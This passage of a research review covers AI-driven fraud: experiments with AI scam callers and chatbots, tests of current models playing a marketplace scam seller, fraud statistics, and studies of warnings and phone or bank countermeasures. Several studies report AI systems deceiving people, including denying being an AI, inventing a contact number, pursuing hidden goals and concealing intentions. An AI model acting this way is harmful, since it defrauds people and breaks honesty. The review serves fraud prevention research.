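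Some participants suspected that they were talking to an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much. Like Ruth, they took their question to a source they shouldn't have relied on. They asked the AI, which denied it, and nearly all of them believed the denial. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so most participants must have noticed some difference between the partners.

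Most participants came from a university community. The researchers argue that these participants were probably better with technology than typical victims, so an AI might do even better against real targets. That is possible, but people who join a university study have good reason to assume their chat partners are safe. The study also required participants to keep talking, so it can't show how many people would have ignored the AI's first message.

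### AI on the phone

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with ViKing, an AI system the researchers built to make phone calls and hold a conversation. They recruited 240 people online to play a secretary at an invented company. ViKing called each person three times and, in one of the calls, tried to obtain one of three fictitious secrets: the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number.

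ViKing got the secret from 124 of the 240 people it called (52%). Before the calls, the researchers had divided people into four groups of 60 and given each group a stronger warning than the last. The two middle results in the table are calculated from the researchers' breakdown of failed calls.

| Instructions before the calls | Gave away the secret |
|---|---|
| Be professional | 77% |
| Also, don't give sensitive information to unknown callers | 58% |
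| The same, with examples such as passwords | 38% |
| A stronger warning, which added that phone scammers had already targeted the company | 33% |

The strongest warning cut disclosure by more than half, but a third of the people who received it still gave the secret away. Real employees might be more careful than these participants, who had nothing to lose, or less careful, because a real warning is rarely fresh in their minds or so closely matched to the call. The experiment had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI was more or less persuasive than a person.

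When the researchers told participants that the caller, ViKing, had been an AI, 82% said they had noticed immediately or after a few exchanges. Yet more than half of all participants had given it what it asked for. People are used to automated calls from legitimate companies, so a synthetic voice may not make them suspect fraud.

Newer voices may be harder to recognise. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 Americans the openings of 16 scam calls, half with AI voices and half with human ones. A separate analysis found that listeners had almost no ability to tell the voices apart. This summarises the result better than the share of voices they identified correctly, 37.5%, because that score counts "unsure" as a wrong answer. The researchers describe the score as worse than chance, but people who answered "unsure" a quarter of the time and guessed the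 rest would also score 37.5% on average.

The clips lasted only 10 to 15 seconds, and listeners couldn't ask the caller questions, so the recordings would not reveal the long pauses and interruptions that gave ViKing away to some people. The AI voices were stock voices, not clones of people the listeners knew, so the study is more relevant to a call from a stranger like Daniel, whose voice Carol has never heard, than to a fake call from her daughter.

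AI callers' scripts also seem almost as convincing as human scammers' scripts. Badhe (2025), in *ScamAgents*, had five people rate 50 AI-generated scam calls and 50 real ones on a scale of 1 to 5. The AI-generated calls scored 3.4 for plausibility and 3.6 for persuasiveness, while the real ones scored 3.6 and 3.9. But the raters read transcripts and judged how well the calls would work on someone else, so the small difference in ratings is weak evidence about how many people would pay.

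### Whether current models will run a scam

These experiments used older models, and a scammer also needs a model that will carry out the scam. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested ten current models on a scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. The seller offers free garden furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee upfront (or $35 if the buyer hesitates), and never delivers. Each model played the seller in 120 conversations, with the same model playing the buyer. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, did not try to bypass the models' safeguards.

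The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third exchange. The models behaved very differently.

| Seller model | Buyer paid in advance | Seller refused or warned the buyer | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 104 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM | 102 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi | 99 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron | 92 | 0 | 1 | 27 |
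| GPT | 90 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen | 89 | 0 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet | 78 | 0 | 41 | 1 |
| Muse | 58 | 55 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus | 25 | 7 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

Refusal rates alone would give a misleading picture of how safe the models were. Claude Opus rarely refused, but it usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery, which prevents the fraud. In 472 conversations, the seller's messages or reasoning showed that it recognised a possible scam, but the buyer still lost the money in 133 of them. In some of those 133, the model reasoned that it was an honest seller who would deliver the furniture.

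Three of the four types of buyer, including one who disliked paying in advance, paid in about 90% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The fourth wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found again, and paid in only 21%. Some sellers invented that proof. Kimi gave this buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

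The 61% doesn't measure how often people would pay. Squire had instructed the simulated buyers to want the furniture and to pay once the seller met certain conditions. Because the same model played both sides, a high payment rate could come from either a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. The experiment shows that many current models will run this scam, but it doesn't establish that they are good at deceiving people.

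AI buyers sometimes suspected that a warning was a prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants to hijack an AI's instructions. Buyers played by Meta's model Muse did so in 35 conversations, and Kimi buyers did so in 5. In one conversation where Muse played both roles, the seller interrupted the scam to tell the buyer not to send money before receiving the furniture. The buyer took the warning for an injection and ignored it, the seller went back to the scam, and the buyer paid.

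This could become a problem for banks if customers let AI agents make payments for them. Developers train models to distrust unexpected messages that try to change what they are doing, and a scam warning is one such message. A bank might avoid this by sending warnings through a channel the agent has reason to trust, or by sending them to the customer instead. Squire's experiment didn't include a bank, so it can't show whether either approach would work.

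The cost of the conversations is probably a better guide to the threat than the success rate. Running both sides of a conversation cost about 1.5 cents, so a scammer who collects $35 from each victim would cover the cost of the AI if only 1 conversation in about 2,300 succeeded. The scammer would also have to pay for marketplace accounts and somewhere to receive the money. Even so, AI could increase fraud without being more persuasive than a person, because scammers who use it can afford far more failed conversations.

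This doesn't contradict the scam workers who said forced labour was cheaper than AI. They were speaking in 2024 and 2025 about friendships that last for weeks, whereas most of Squire's buyers paid after a few short messages.

### How much real fraud involves AI

The most useful count comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which records 22,364 complaints with AI-related information to the bureau's online crime centre in 2025, with losses of $893 million. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in total that year, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to the news site PPC Land. AI-related complaints therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. The table compares the AI-related losses with the FBI totals for several types of crime.

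| US losses reported in 2025 | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise (fake messages from bosses or suppliers) | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 1% |

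These figures count complaints that mention AI, not scams that an AI conducted. A victim might have seen a fake video of a celebrity or heard a cloned voice, and then dealt with a human scammer. Some complaints may be about fake investments advertised as using AI for trading. Victims reported losing just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total, to "distress" scams, in which criminals can use a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble.

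The count could also be far too low, because victims often can't tell that they are dealing with an AI. If they recognise it in one case in five, the true share of complaints would be about 11%; if one in 20, about 44%. The FBI says the gap between AI-related investment losses and all investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't realise AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would be the same if most of those scams didn't use AI. The FBI's comparison with 2023 and 2024 has no AI figures for those years, so it can't show a trend.

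AI companies can see what scammers type into their chatbots, which victims and banks can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to create fake identities and to write and translate messages for investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams. The report is good evidence that the network used AI, but it contains little information about the harm. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people. It doesn't know the total losses and couldn't verify the scammers' claims that some victims had lost thousands of dollars.

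OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes the case closest to AI-driven persuasion fraud. A fake dating agency in Cambodia targeted young Indonesian men with both an automated chatbot and messages that people produced with ChatGPT, a combination OpenAI calls unusual. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had reported that the malicious users the company banned were mostly adding AI to their existing methods, which matches what the scam workers told Gressel and colleagues.

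OpenAI can report only the misuse it detects on its own products, and this kind of scam is hard to detect. Gressel and colleagues tested three companies' content filters on 250 simulated romance-scam chats and found that none reliably detected the scam, because the messages looked friendly and harmless. A gang that runs a fully automated scam on its own computers would not appear in OpenAI's reports.

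OpenAI has also said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The company based this estimate on its internal data. The estimate compares how often people use ChatGPT for each purpose, but it doesn't measure harm, since one scammer with an AI could deceive hundreds of people while someone who asks about a suspicious text protects perhaps one.

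*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) examined text-message scams that people had posted on Reddit and found that more than 95% resembled others in meaning but not in sentence structure. An AI that rewrites the same message for each target would produce this pattern, but so would many people writing their own versions of the same scam. The researchers say they couldn't tell which messages an AI had written or how much AI had influenced them.

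Better figures would have to come from the scammers' side. Police who raid a scam compound could take a random sample of conversations from its computers and record whether a person or a program sent each reply. AI companies could publish the number of scam accounts they ban and the share that ran automated conversations. Banks could then match the victims in those conversations to their own payment records to find out whether an AI was still writing the messages when the warning appeared.

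## Whether warnings protect people from a persuasive AI

In the phone experiment with the AI caller ViKing, the strongest warning more than halved the share of people who gave away a secret. Researchers have also tested warnings against chatbots that argue for a policy, recommend a product or flatter the user. Some of these warnings cut the AI's influence by about half, while others made little or no difference. The effective warnings generally revealed that the AI might have an aim of its own. But no participants risked losing their savings, and the AI usually wasn't told about the warning, so a bank's warning would probably be less effective against an AI scammer.

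### Why recognising persuasion might help

The persuasion knowledge model, which Friestad and Wright proposed in 1994, holds that people respond differently to a message once they recognise it as an attempt to persuade them. Someone who hears a stranger praise a camera may take it as friendly advice. If she then learns that he earns a commission on each sale, she may wonder what he has left out. She may also resist simply because she dislikes being pushed.

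A warning should therefore help most when it reveals an intention people didn't know about. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) supports this with earlier research on sponsored Facebook posts, which found that disclosure added little where the intent to persuade was already obvious.

According to inoculation theory, a related idea, people can build resistance to manipulation by encountering weakened examples of it beforehand. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on AI education, describes an experiment in which about 5.4 million YouTube users saw 90-second videos about manipulation techniques. Viewers became better at identifying the techniques, but that doesn't show that they became harder to manipulate. The Ugandan audio game is better evidence, because players practised refusing scammers and then lost less money.

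But a warning can fail even when people recognize their own situation in it. Mrs B saw that her bank had described her situation almost exactly, and she still tried to pay the scammers.

### Revealing the AI's aim

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in July 2026. Each participant rated a policy, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated the policy again. The researchers chose 60 policies on which AI had been fairly persuasive in an earlier study.

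About a third of the participants saw no disclosure. Another third saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, which both told them they were talking to an AI. For the rest, the card and banner also said the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. The card quoted those instructions, including the order to hide this aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no disclosure, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points when people knew the chatbot's aim. Revealing the aim cut the chatbot's influence by about half, though the true reduction could plausibly be from a third to nearly three-quarters.

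The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of people in every group knew this, including those who saw no label. This raises doubts about how much protection people get from the EU law that, since August 2026, has required chatbot providers to tell users they are dealing with an AI.

People who were told the chatbot's aim seem to have examined its arguments more critically. 15.5% of them openly disagreed with it at least once, compared with 7.1% of those who saw no disclosure. They didn't leave the conversation sooner, and they were hardly any angrier. About a fifth didn't correctly recall the disclosure afterwards. Among those who did, the researchers estimate that it reduced the chatbot's influence by 8.6 points, compared with 6.8 points among everyone who was shown it.

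The result depends on self-reported opinions, though, and people who have just read that a chatbot will try to change their minds may not like to admit that it succeeded.

A more general warning can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed housing policy or one of 15 other political questions with an AI that tried to shift their views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that people can prompt AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. This warning reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 59%.

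The warning prevented only a small change, about 2 points on a 100-point scale. But the percentage may understate how well the warning worked. The AI usually argued against participants' initial views, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Some of the change in the unwarned group therefore wasn't persuasion, and no warning could have prevented it.

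The warning also had no significant effect on people's general trust in AI. This is encouraging because a warning that made people distrust every chatbot would lead them to ignore good advice too.

### Two warnings that did much less

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book, which they could keep or exchange for $1. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described it neutrally, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored one, compared with 61.2% when the chatbot actively promoted those books. In another group, where people were told that the chatbot would promote some of the books and saw those books labelled "Sponsored", 55.5% still chose one.

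The 5.7-point difference was not statistically significant. It is about a sixth of the 34 points that active promotion added, but the estimate is so imprecise that the warning could have removed nearly half of the AI's influence or none of it. The researchers also tested the unwarned group in January and the warned group in February, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The sponsored books were chosen at random and were on average no worse than the others, so participants had little reason to resist the AI's advice. A customer who learns that an AI is steering her towards a bad investment has a much better reason to ignore it.

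Warnings about flattery were also disappointing. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic AI, which took their side whether or not they were right. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A stronger version added that this can harm relationships and well-being.

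Both banners slightly reduced people's trust in the AI, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). But the banners didn't reliably make people less sure they were in the right or more willing to repair the relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see the AI but not how much it influences them.

The gap may be narrower than that suggests. The banners reduced how objective people thought the AI was by 0.11 standard deviations, and their confidence that they were in the right by an estimated 0.08 to 0.09. These effects are almost the same size, although only the first was statistically significant. The experiment had no group that talked to a neutral AI, so it can't show what share of the flattery's effect the banners removed.

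The banners didn't change how much people felt that the AI understood and cared for them. This matters for romance scams because a victim who learns that an online partner flatters people may still feel loved.

In a much smaller experiment, *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot that sometimes received data on their heart rate and pupil size. After learning about the monitoring, people rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their opinions moved about as much as before. The researchers always revealed the monitoring halfway through the session, so practice or tiredness could explain the lower ratings.

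### Warnings that respond to the conversation

A warning banner stays the same whatever the AI writes. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), a second AI, called a warden, read the conversation as it happened. After each message from the first AI, the warden could privately warn the user about possible manipulation and suggest how to respond.

The researchers gave 120 people four tasks: hire a candidate, give a coding assistant access to files, choose a business strategy and pick an investment fund. In two of the tasks, the AI adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the user to hire the weaker candidate. The adviser achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one.

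The investment task is the closest to fraud. An AI broker pushed a worse fund because that fund paid a high fee, and the warden cut the broker's success rate by 45 percentage points. The exact figure is uncertain because the task had only about 60 conversations in total, with and without the warden. In simulations where an AI also played the user, even wardens much weaker than the manipulative AI reduced its success rate by an average of 21 points. If that holds for people, a phone company wouldn't need a better model than the scammers' to help protect its customers.

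The warden also interfered with honest advice. When the adviser had no hidden goal, the warden lowered the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points. In the investment task, it sometimes treated sensible advice about expected returns as manipulation. Half of the advisers in the experiment were manipulative. If only 1 in 1,000 were, the warden would cause about 245 bad decisions for each one it prevented.

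*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect from a similar approach. In the study, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. For some participants, the chat window labelled the manipulative tactics in the AI's replies, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the AI stood to gain. These participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than those of people who saw an ordinary chat.

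That figure applies to fairly subtle manipulation. In early interviews, people found that the labels added little when the AI was obviously manipulative, so the researchers made the AI subtler for the main experiment.

Both systems have to read the conversation, which a bank normally can't do. A phone or messaging app could if users allowed it.

### A lesson before the conversation

Teaching people how AI works may also make them harder to persuade. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 274 participants. Some played a 15-minute game in which they took the part of a language model in training, which included examples of how such models persuade and manipulate. Others watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to an AI that asked for a charity donation, recommended a hotel or tried to get money out of them.

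The AI persuaded 59% of the people who had watched the video and 48% of those who had played the game. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by an estimated 42%, but the true effect could be close to zero.

The request for money most resembles a scam. The AI had no good cause to offer and could use any argument. Of the 34 people who had watched the video, 11 agreed to pay, compared with 11 of the 42 who had played the game. This difference of 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the results are compatible with the game reducing agreement by as much as 27 points or increasing it by as much as 14. Participants also knew that the researchers would take no real money.

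People who had played the game were also somewhat less likely to give to charity, so the game may have made them more reluctant in general, which was also a drawback of the scam tips in Kenya.

### Why the results differ

The table compares the main experiments. The percentages in the last column measure different things, so a larger one doesn't necessarily mean a better warning.

| Experiment | What people learned | When | Effect on the AI's influence |
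|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | They are talking to an AI | Before and during | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | The AI's aim and instructions | Before and during | Opinions moved about half as far |
| Orchinik and Rand | AI models can have motives and select facts | Before | Opinions moved 48% less |
| Fan and colleagues | How AI models learn and persuade | Before | Share persuaded fell from 59% to 48% |
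| Salvi and colleagues | The chatbot promotes certain books | Before and during | Share choosing those books fell from 61% to 56%, not significant |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | The AI may flatter them | During | No reliable change |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | The AI may be manipulating them now | During | Success rate fell from 65% to 30% |
| Smith and colleagues | The tactics and hidden aims in its replies | During | Beliefs moved 78% less |

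A warning's effect seems to depend most on whether it gives people new information. The AI label gave them none and had no detectable effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the same with a similar label. The sponsorship warning is a partial exception, because people did learn from it that the chatbot was promoting certain books. But shoppers are used to sponsored products, and these books did them no harm.

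A warning probably doesn't have to be very specific. Orchinik and Rand's general warning reduced the change in people's views by 3.2 points, and a version that also revealed which side the AI would argue for reduced it by 3.5. This comparison is also imprecise, and the true difference could be about 3 points. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people learned the AI's aim, its methods and that it had been told to hide both, all at once, so it's unclear which mattered.

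The effect of timing is harder to judge because none of these experiments tested the same warning at different times. The two systems that commented during the conversation had large effects, but so did a single paragraph shown beforehand, and a banner that stayed up throughout a conversation about a personal conflict did little. The warden and the labelled chat may have worked well because they pointed to something the AI had just written. That makes it harder for people to dismiss a warning as meant for someone else, as victims in China did with their payment app's notices.

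### From opinions and books to savings

Warnings may work better in scams than in these experiments because people have more to lose. Carol would have reason to listen if she learned the caller wanted her £9,000, whereas a reader loses nothing by choosing a sponsored book. On Alipay, where real money was at stake, a direct warning nearly halved fraud, although the scammers were presumably human. But once someone has made a first payment, high stakes probably make a warning harder to believe, as Jayne's case suggests.

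Warnings are probably less effective after a longer relationship. The participants had met the AI minutes earlier, and most of them saw the warning before the AI could persuade them. A bank's warning appears when the customer is about to pay, which in a romance scam may be after months of affectionate messages. People can develop considerable trust in as little as a week, as they did in Gressel and colleagues' experiment.

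A bank also knows less than the researchers did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could quote the chatbot's instructions, while a bank can only tell Carol that her payment looks like a scam. The general warning also worked, which suggests that a bank doesn't have to be certain. But the participants had no reason to distrust the researchers, whereas a scammer may have told the victim that the bank's staff are criminals. On balance, this difference too probably makes warnings look more effective in the experiments than they would be in a scam.

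The AI label, on the other hand, could be much more useful in a scam. It failed in the experiment because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A man who believes he has a girlfriend in Singapore doesn't know that, and finding out could end the scam. But it is hard to get this information to him, because criminals will ignore a legal duty to label their chatbots and his bank can't see who is writing the messages. If he asks the chatbot whether it is an AI, it can convincingly deny it, as Gressel and colleagues' system did.

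It is also hard to estimate how many payments a warning would prevent from how much it reduces a change of opinion. Suppose a victim's confidence in an investment starts at 10 out of 100, and she pays once it passes 50. If the scammer would otherwise raise it by 60 points, a warning that halves his influence leaves her at 40, and she doesn't pay. If he would otherwise raise it by 90 points, the same warning leaves her at 55, and she pays. A warning that halves an AI's influence could therefore stop many short scams but few long ones, which have more time to build confidence.

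### When the AI knows about the warning

In most of these experiments, the AI couldn't prepare an answer to the warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen, and the warden's messages were private. Participants could have mentioned the warning, but the AI had no instructions for dealing with it. Real victims do tell the scammer about warnings, as Mrs B did, and an AI scammer could also predict the warning, as Daniel did with Carol. The experiments therefore almost certainly make warnings look more effective than they would be against a scammer who coaches the victim.

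The shopping experiment comes closest to testing an AI that can respond to a warning. Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot that sponsored books would carry a visible label, and instructed it to promote them strongly anyway. It occasionally turned the warning into a selling point by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality. A scammer's AI could also use a bank's warning to help persuade a victim, as some human scammers already do.

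This experiment still doesn't test coaching, because the chatbot had to be open about the sponsorship and had no instructions to explain the label away. Apart from occasionally praising sponsorship, it used almost the same techniques as the chatbot in the unlabelled group, so its responses probably don't explain why the label had so little effect.

Another part of the experiment shows that an AI can change its approach to avoid suspicion. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, it praised the sponsored books less and described the others more fairly. It became less persuasive, but 40.7% of participants still chose a sponsored book, and participants were about half as good at identifying which books it had promoted. An AI with information about banks' warnings could likewise avoid the signs they describe, for instance by never using the words "safe account".

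Researchers could test coaching directly without risking anyone's savings. They could give participants £20 to keep, have them chat for a week with an AI that recommends a worthless investment, and show the same warning to everyone who tries to pay. For a random half, the AI would be given the warning's text in advance and instructed to overcome it. Suppose 30% of people paid when the AI hadn't been given the warning and 45% when it had. By the usual sample-size formula, about 160 people at the payment screen in each group would be enough to detect that difference.

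## Which measures still work when an AI coaches the victim

Researchers don't appear to have tested a bank's warnings, holds or phone calls against an AI that coaches the victim, so the answer has to be inferred from evidence on human coaching, persuasive chatbots and fraud controls. That evidence suggests that measures will work best if they don't depend on what the victim believes or tells the bank. But even those measures would face many more scam attempts, and that increase could cost victims as much as better coaching would.

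### The argument that warnings will weaken most

The argument has two premises:

1. Measures that work through the victim's judgement are weaker when someone coaches the victim.
2. An AI can coach every victim at once, whereas a human scammer can coach only a few.

If both are true, the spread of AI should weaken these measures more than any others.

Ombudsmen's case files support the idea that coaching weakens warnings. Mr A denied in all four calls that anyone had told him to lie, and Mrs B took her bank's accurate warning straight to the scammers. But the files can't show how much coaching weakens a warning, and nobody seems to have measured how often the same warning stops coached and uncoached customers. Some of the difference may also come from who gets coached. A person who has watched a fake investment grow for two months would be hard to dissuade even if the scammer stopped coaching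 them.

The premise about scale has less support from real cases. Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the most skilled people handle the payment stage, and there seems to be no documented case of an AI guiding a victim through a bank's checks. Price would not stop scammers from using AI to coach every victim of a short scam, since a conversation cost 1.5 cents in Squire's marketplace experiment.

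Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because AI could weaken the other measures in different ways. Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, point out that criminals recruit many mule-account holders through job offers and romance scams. An AI that can persuade Carol to send her savings might also persuade students to lend their accounts.

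### Why the effect could be smaller

Human scammers already coach some victims, so banks' real-world results already reflect some coaching. Suppose a warning stops 60% of uncoached victims and 20% of coached ones. If scammers now coach 40% of victims, the warning stops 44% overall, and AI coaching of every victim would cut that to 20%. If scammers already coach 80%, the drop would be smaller, from 28% to 20%. The share of victims now coached is unknown. The results of the British app experiment could fall the most, because nobody coached its participants.

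AI may also increase the number of scam attempts more than it improves them. In the week-long chat experiment, the AI did better than briefly trained amateurs, not professional scammers. If an AI coach is only as good as Daniel, customers whom a human scammer would have coached anyway are no worse off. The added harm would fall on people whom scammers previously had no time to call. Warnings may keep some of their effect, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot moved opinions by only 6.3 points once people knew its aim.

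Banks will adapt as well. Frontier Economics found that UK providers had strengthened their controls on both outgoing and incoming payments since 2023, and that the refund rule seemed to have improved the commercial case for anti-fraud technology. Improvements to risk scoring stay effective longer than new warnings, because scammers can read any warning a bank shows its customers and prepare an answer to it, but they can't see the risk score behind it and have to guess what raised it.

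These objections make the size of the effect very uncertain, but a coach can still explain away some measures and not others.

### What each measure needs from the victim

| Measure | What it needs from the victim | What a coach can influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and cancel buttons | To read, believe and act | What she thinks the warning means | Effect measured, mostly without a coach; weakening inferred |
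| Payee name check | To know which name to expect | The name she expects and how she explains a mismatch | Some effect on scams measured; weakening inferred |
| Questions and calls from the bank | Truthful answers | Her answers | Inferred from individual cases |
| Payment hold | To reconsider, unless the bank finds the fraud itself | How she uses the time, but not what the bank finds | Inferred |
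| Alert during a scam call | To trust the alert and hang up | Whether she trusts it | Effect on suspicion measured, but not on payments |
| Phone that ends fake bank calls | A participating bank's app | Little, once the call has ended | Inferred from the design |
| Device signal that someone is coaching her | Permission | Whether she leaves it switched on | Inferred, with no published accuracy |
| Receiving provider's account checks | Nothing | Nothing she says reaches this bank | Falls in fraud measured; resistance to AI inferred |
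| AI that poses as a victim | Nothing | Nothing | Mostly simulated |

A bank that detects a suspicious payment without the victim's help may still release it if she says it is genuine. Whether a measure works when the victim is being coached therefore depends on both what triggers the alert and what the bank does next. Singapore's restriction orders take the decision away from the victim altogether, which is one reason police rarely use them.

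### How volume and coaching combine

A simple model separates the effect of more conversations from the effect of better coaching:

losses = conversations × share reaching payment × (1 − share stopped) × average amount

All the numbers below are invented. They assume that 2% of conversations reach a payment and that the average payment is £3,000.

| Scenario | Conversations | Attempted payments | Share stopped | Losses |
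|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100,000 | 2,000 | 50% | £3 million |
| Better coaching only | 100,000 | 2,000 | 25% | £4.5 million |
| More conversations only | 200,000 | 4,000 | 50% | £6 million |
| Both | 200,000 | 4,000 | 25% | £9 million |
| More conversations, better controls | 200,000 | 4,000 | 75% | £3 million |

If scam conversations double and the share of payments that banks stop falls from 50% to 25%, losses triple. To keep losses at their original level, banks would have to stop 75% of the payments if conversations doubled, and 95% if they increased tenfold.

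That last figure is probably too pessimistic, because an AI that contacts ten times as many people will reach many who are less likely to pay. If the share of people contacted who try to pay fell from 2% to 0.5%, attempted payments would rise from 2,000 to 5,000, and banks would have to stop 80% of them.

The model also shows how much banks would have to improve the controls that don't rely on the victim. Suppose warnings and calls now stop a third of attempted payments and these other controls stop a quarter of the rest, so that together they stop half. If coaching made the warnings and calls useless, the other controls would still stop 25%, as in the "both" row. To bring losses back to £3 million, they would have to stop 75%, three times their present share. If the warnings and calls kept half of their effect, the other controls would still have to stop 70% of the remaining payments.

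### Alerts during a scam call

A bank's warning usually appears after the scammer has done most of the persuading, but an alert on the victim's phone could appear while it is still happening. *LLM Wardens* showed that alerting people during the conversation can work against a manipulative chatbot, and *SCRIPTMIND*, a study by researchers in South Korea, tested a similar idea on a phone scam.

The researchers trained small language models on 571 real cases in which scammers had posed as prosecutors. The models use the conversation so far to judge whether the call is a scam, predict the caller's next statement and explain what he is trying to do. The predictions are meant to confirm a listener's suspicion when she reads "he will now ask for your balance" and then hears the caller ask for it. Daniel gained Carol's trust by predicting the bank's warning, and this approach uses the same method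 against the scammer.

The team ran a preliminary test with eight adults, then played 90 others a simulated call in five stages. After each stage, the listeners rated the caller from 1 to 7, where 5 or more meant "scammer". One group of 30 saw no alerts. Another saw one alert, in the fourth stage, when the caller asked about bank accounts. The last group saw predictions throughout, with a police logo and the words "This is a scam call".

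| Average suspicion (1 to 7) | No alert | One alert, in stage 4 | Predictions throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A fake case | 5.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| 2. The listener's supposed involvement | 4.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| 3. A "recorded investigation" | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 4. Questions about bank accounts | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| 5. Notice of a summons | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5.7 |

The three groups differed significantly only in the last two stages. The averages don't support the researchers' conclusion that continuous predictions work better than a single warning, or their finding that a single warning works no better than none. The single-alert group saw nothing before stage 4, so a comparison across the whole call understates the alert's effect. From stage 4 on, that group was almost as suspicious as the one that saw predictions throughout, and the small gap could easily be due to chance. In stage 5, the single-alert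 group was significantly more suspicious than the group with no alert, according to a standard test on the published averages.

A well-timed alert may therefore work nearly as well as constant commentary. The third stage is more worrying, because people who had been reading "This is a scam call" since the start still averaged only 4.6, between "not sure" and "scammer", while the caller calmly explained his procedure.

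The experiment measured suspicion, not whether anyone would have paid or hung up. The caller's voice was recorded, so he couldn't explain the alert away, and the researchers showed only predictions they had judged accurate. A real system would also raise false alarms. The best model classified 98% of test conversations correctly and wrongly flagged roughly 2% of the genuine ones. If 1 call in 1,000 were a scam, there would be about 20 false alarms for each scam it caught.

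The model also relies on scammers' habits. It could predict the Korean callers because they tended to make the same points in the same order. An AI that adapts to each listener may be less predictable, although it still has to ask for money at some point.

### What phones can already do

Google has built several such protections into Android, and they differ in how much the victim has to do. Google's *Android expands pilot for in-call scam protection for financial apps* describes a warning that appears when someone opens a participating bank's app while sharing their screen on a call with an unsaved number. The user can end the call and the screen sharing with one tap, but has to wait 30 seconds to continue. Google says this delay helps break the scammer's "spell".

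Google says the UK pilot helped thousands of people end calls that could have cost them a lot of money, and most major UK banks now take part. Google doesn't say how many people saw the warning and carried on, or how many calls were harmless, so this total has the same weakness as NAB's totals for abandoned payments. The scammer stays on the line during the 30 seconds unless the victim hangs up.

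Verified financial calls need no decision from the victim. According to Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026), when a call appears to come from a participating bank, the phone checks with the bank's app whether the bank is really calling. If it isn't, the phone ends the call. Banks can also list numbers they never call from, and the phone ends any call that appears to come from one.

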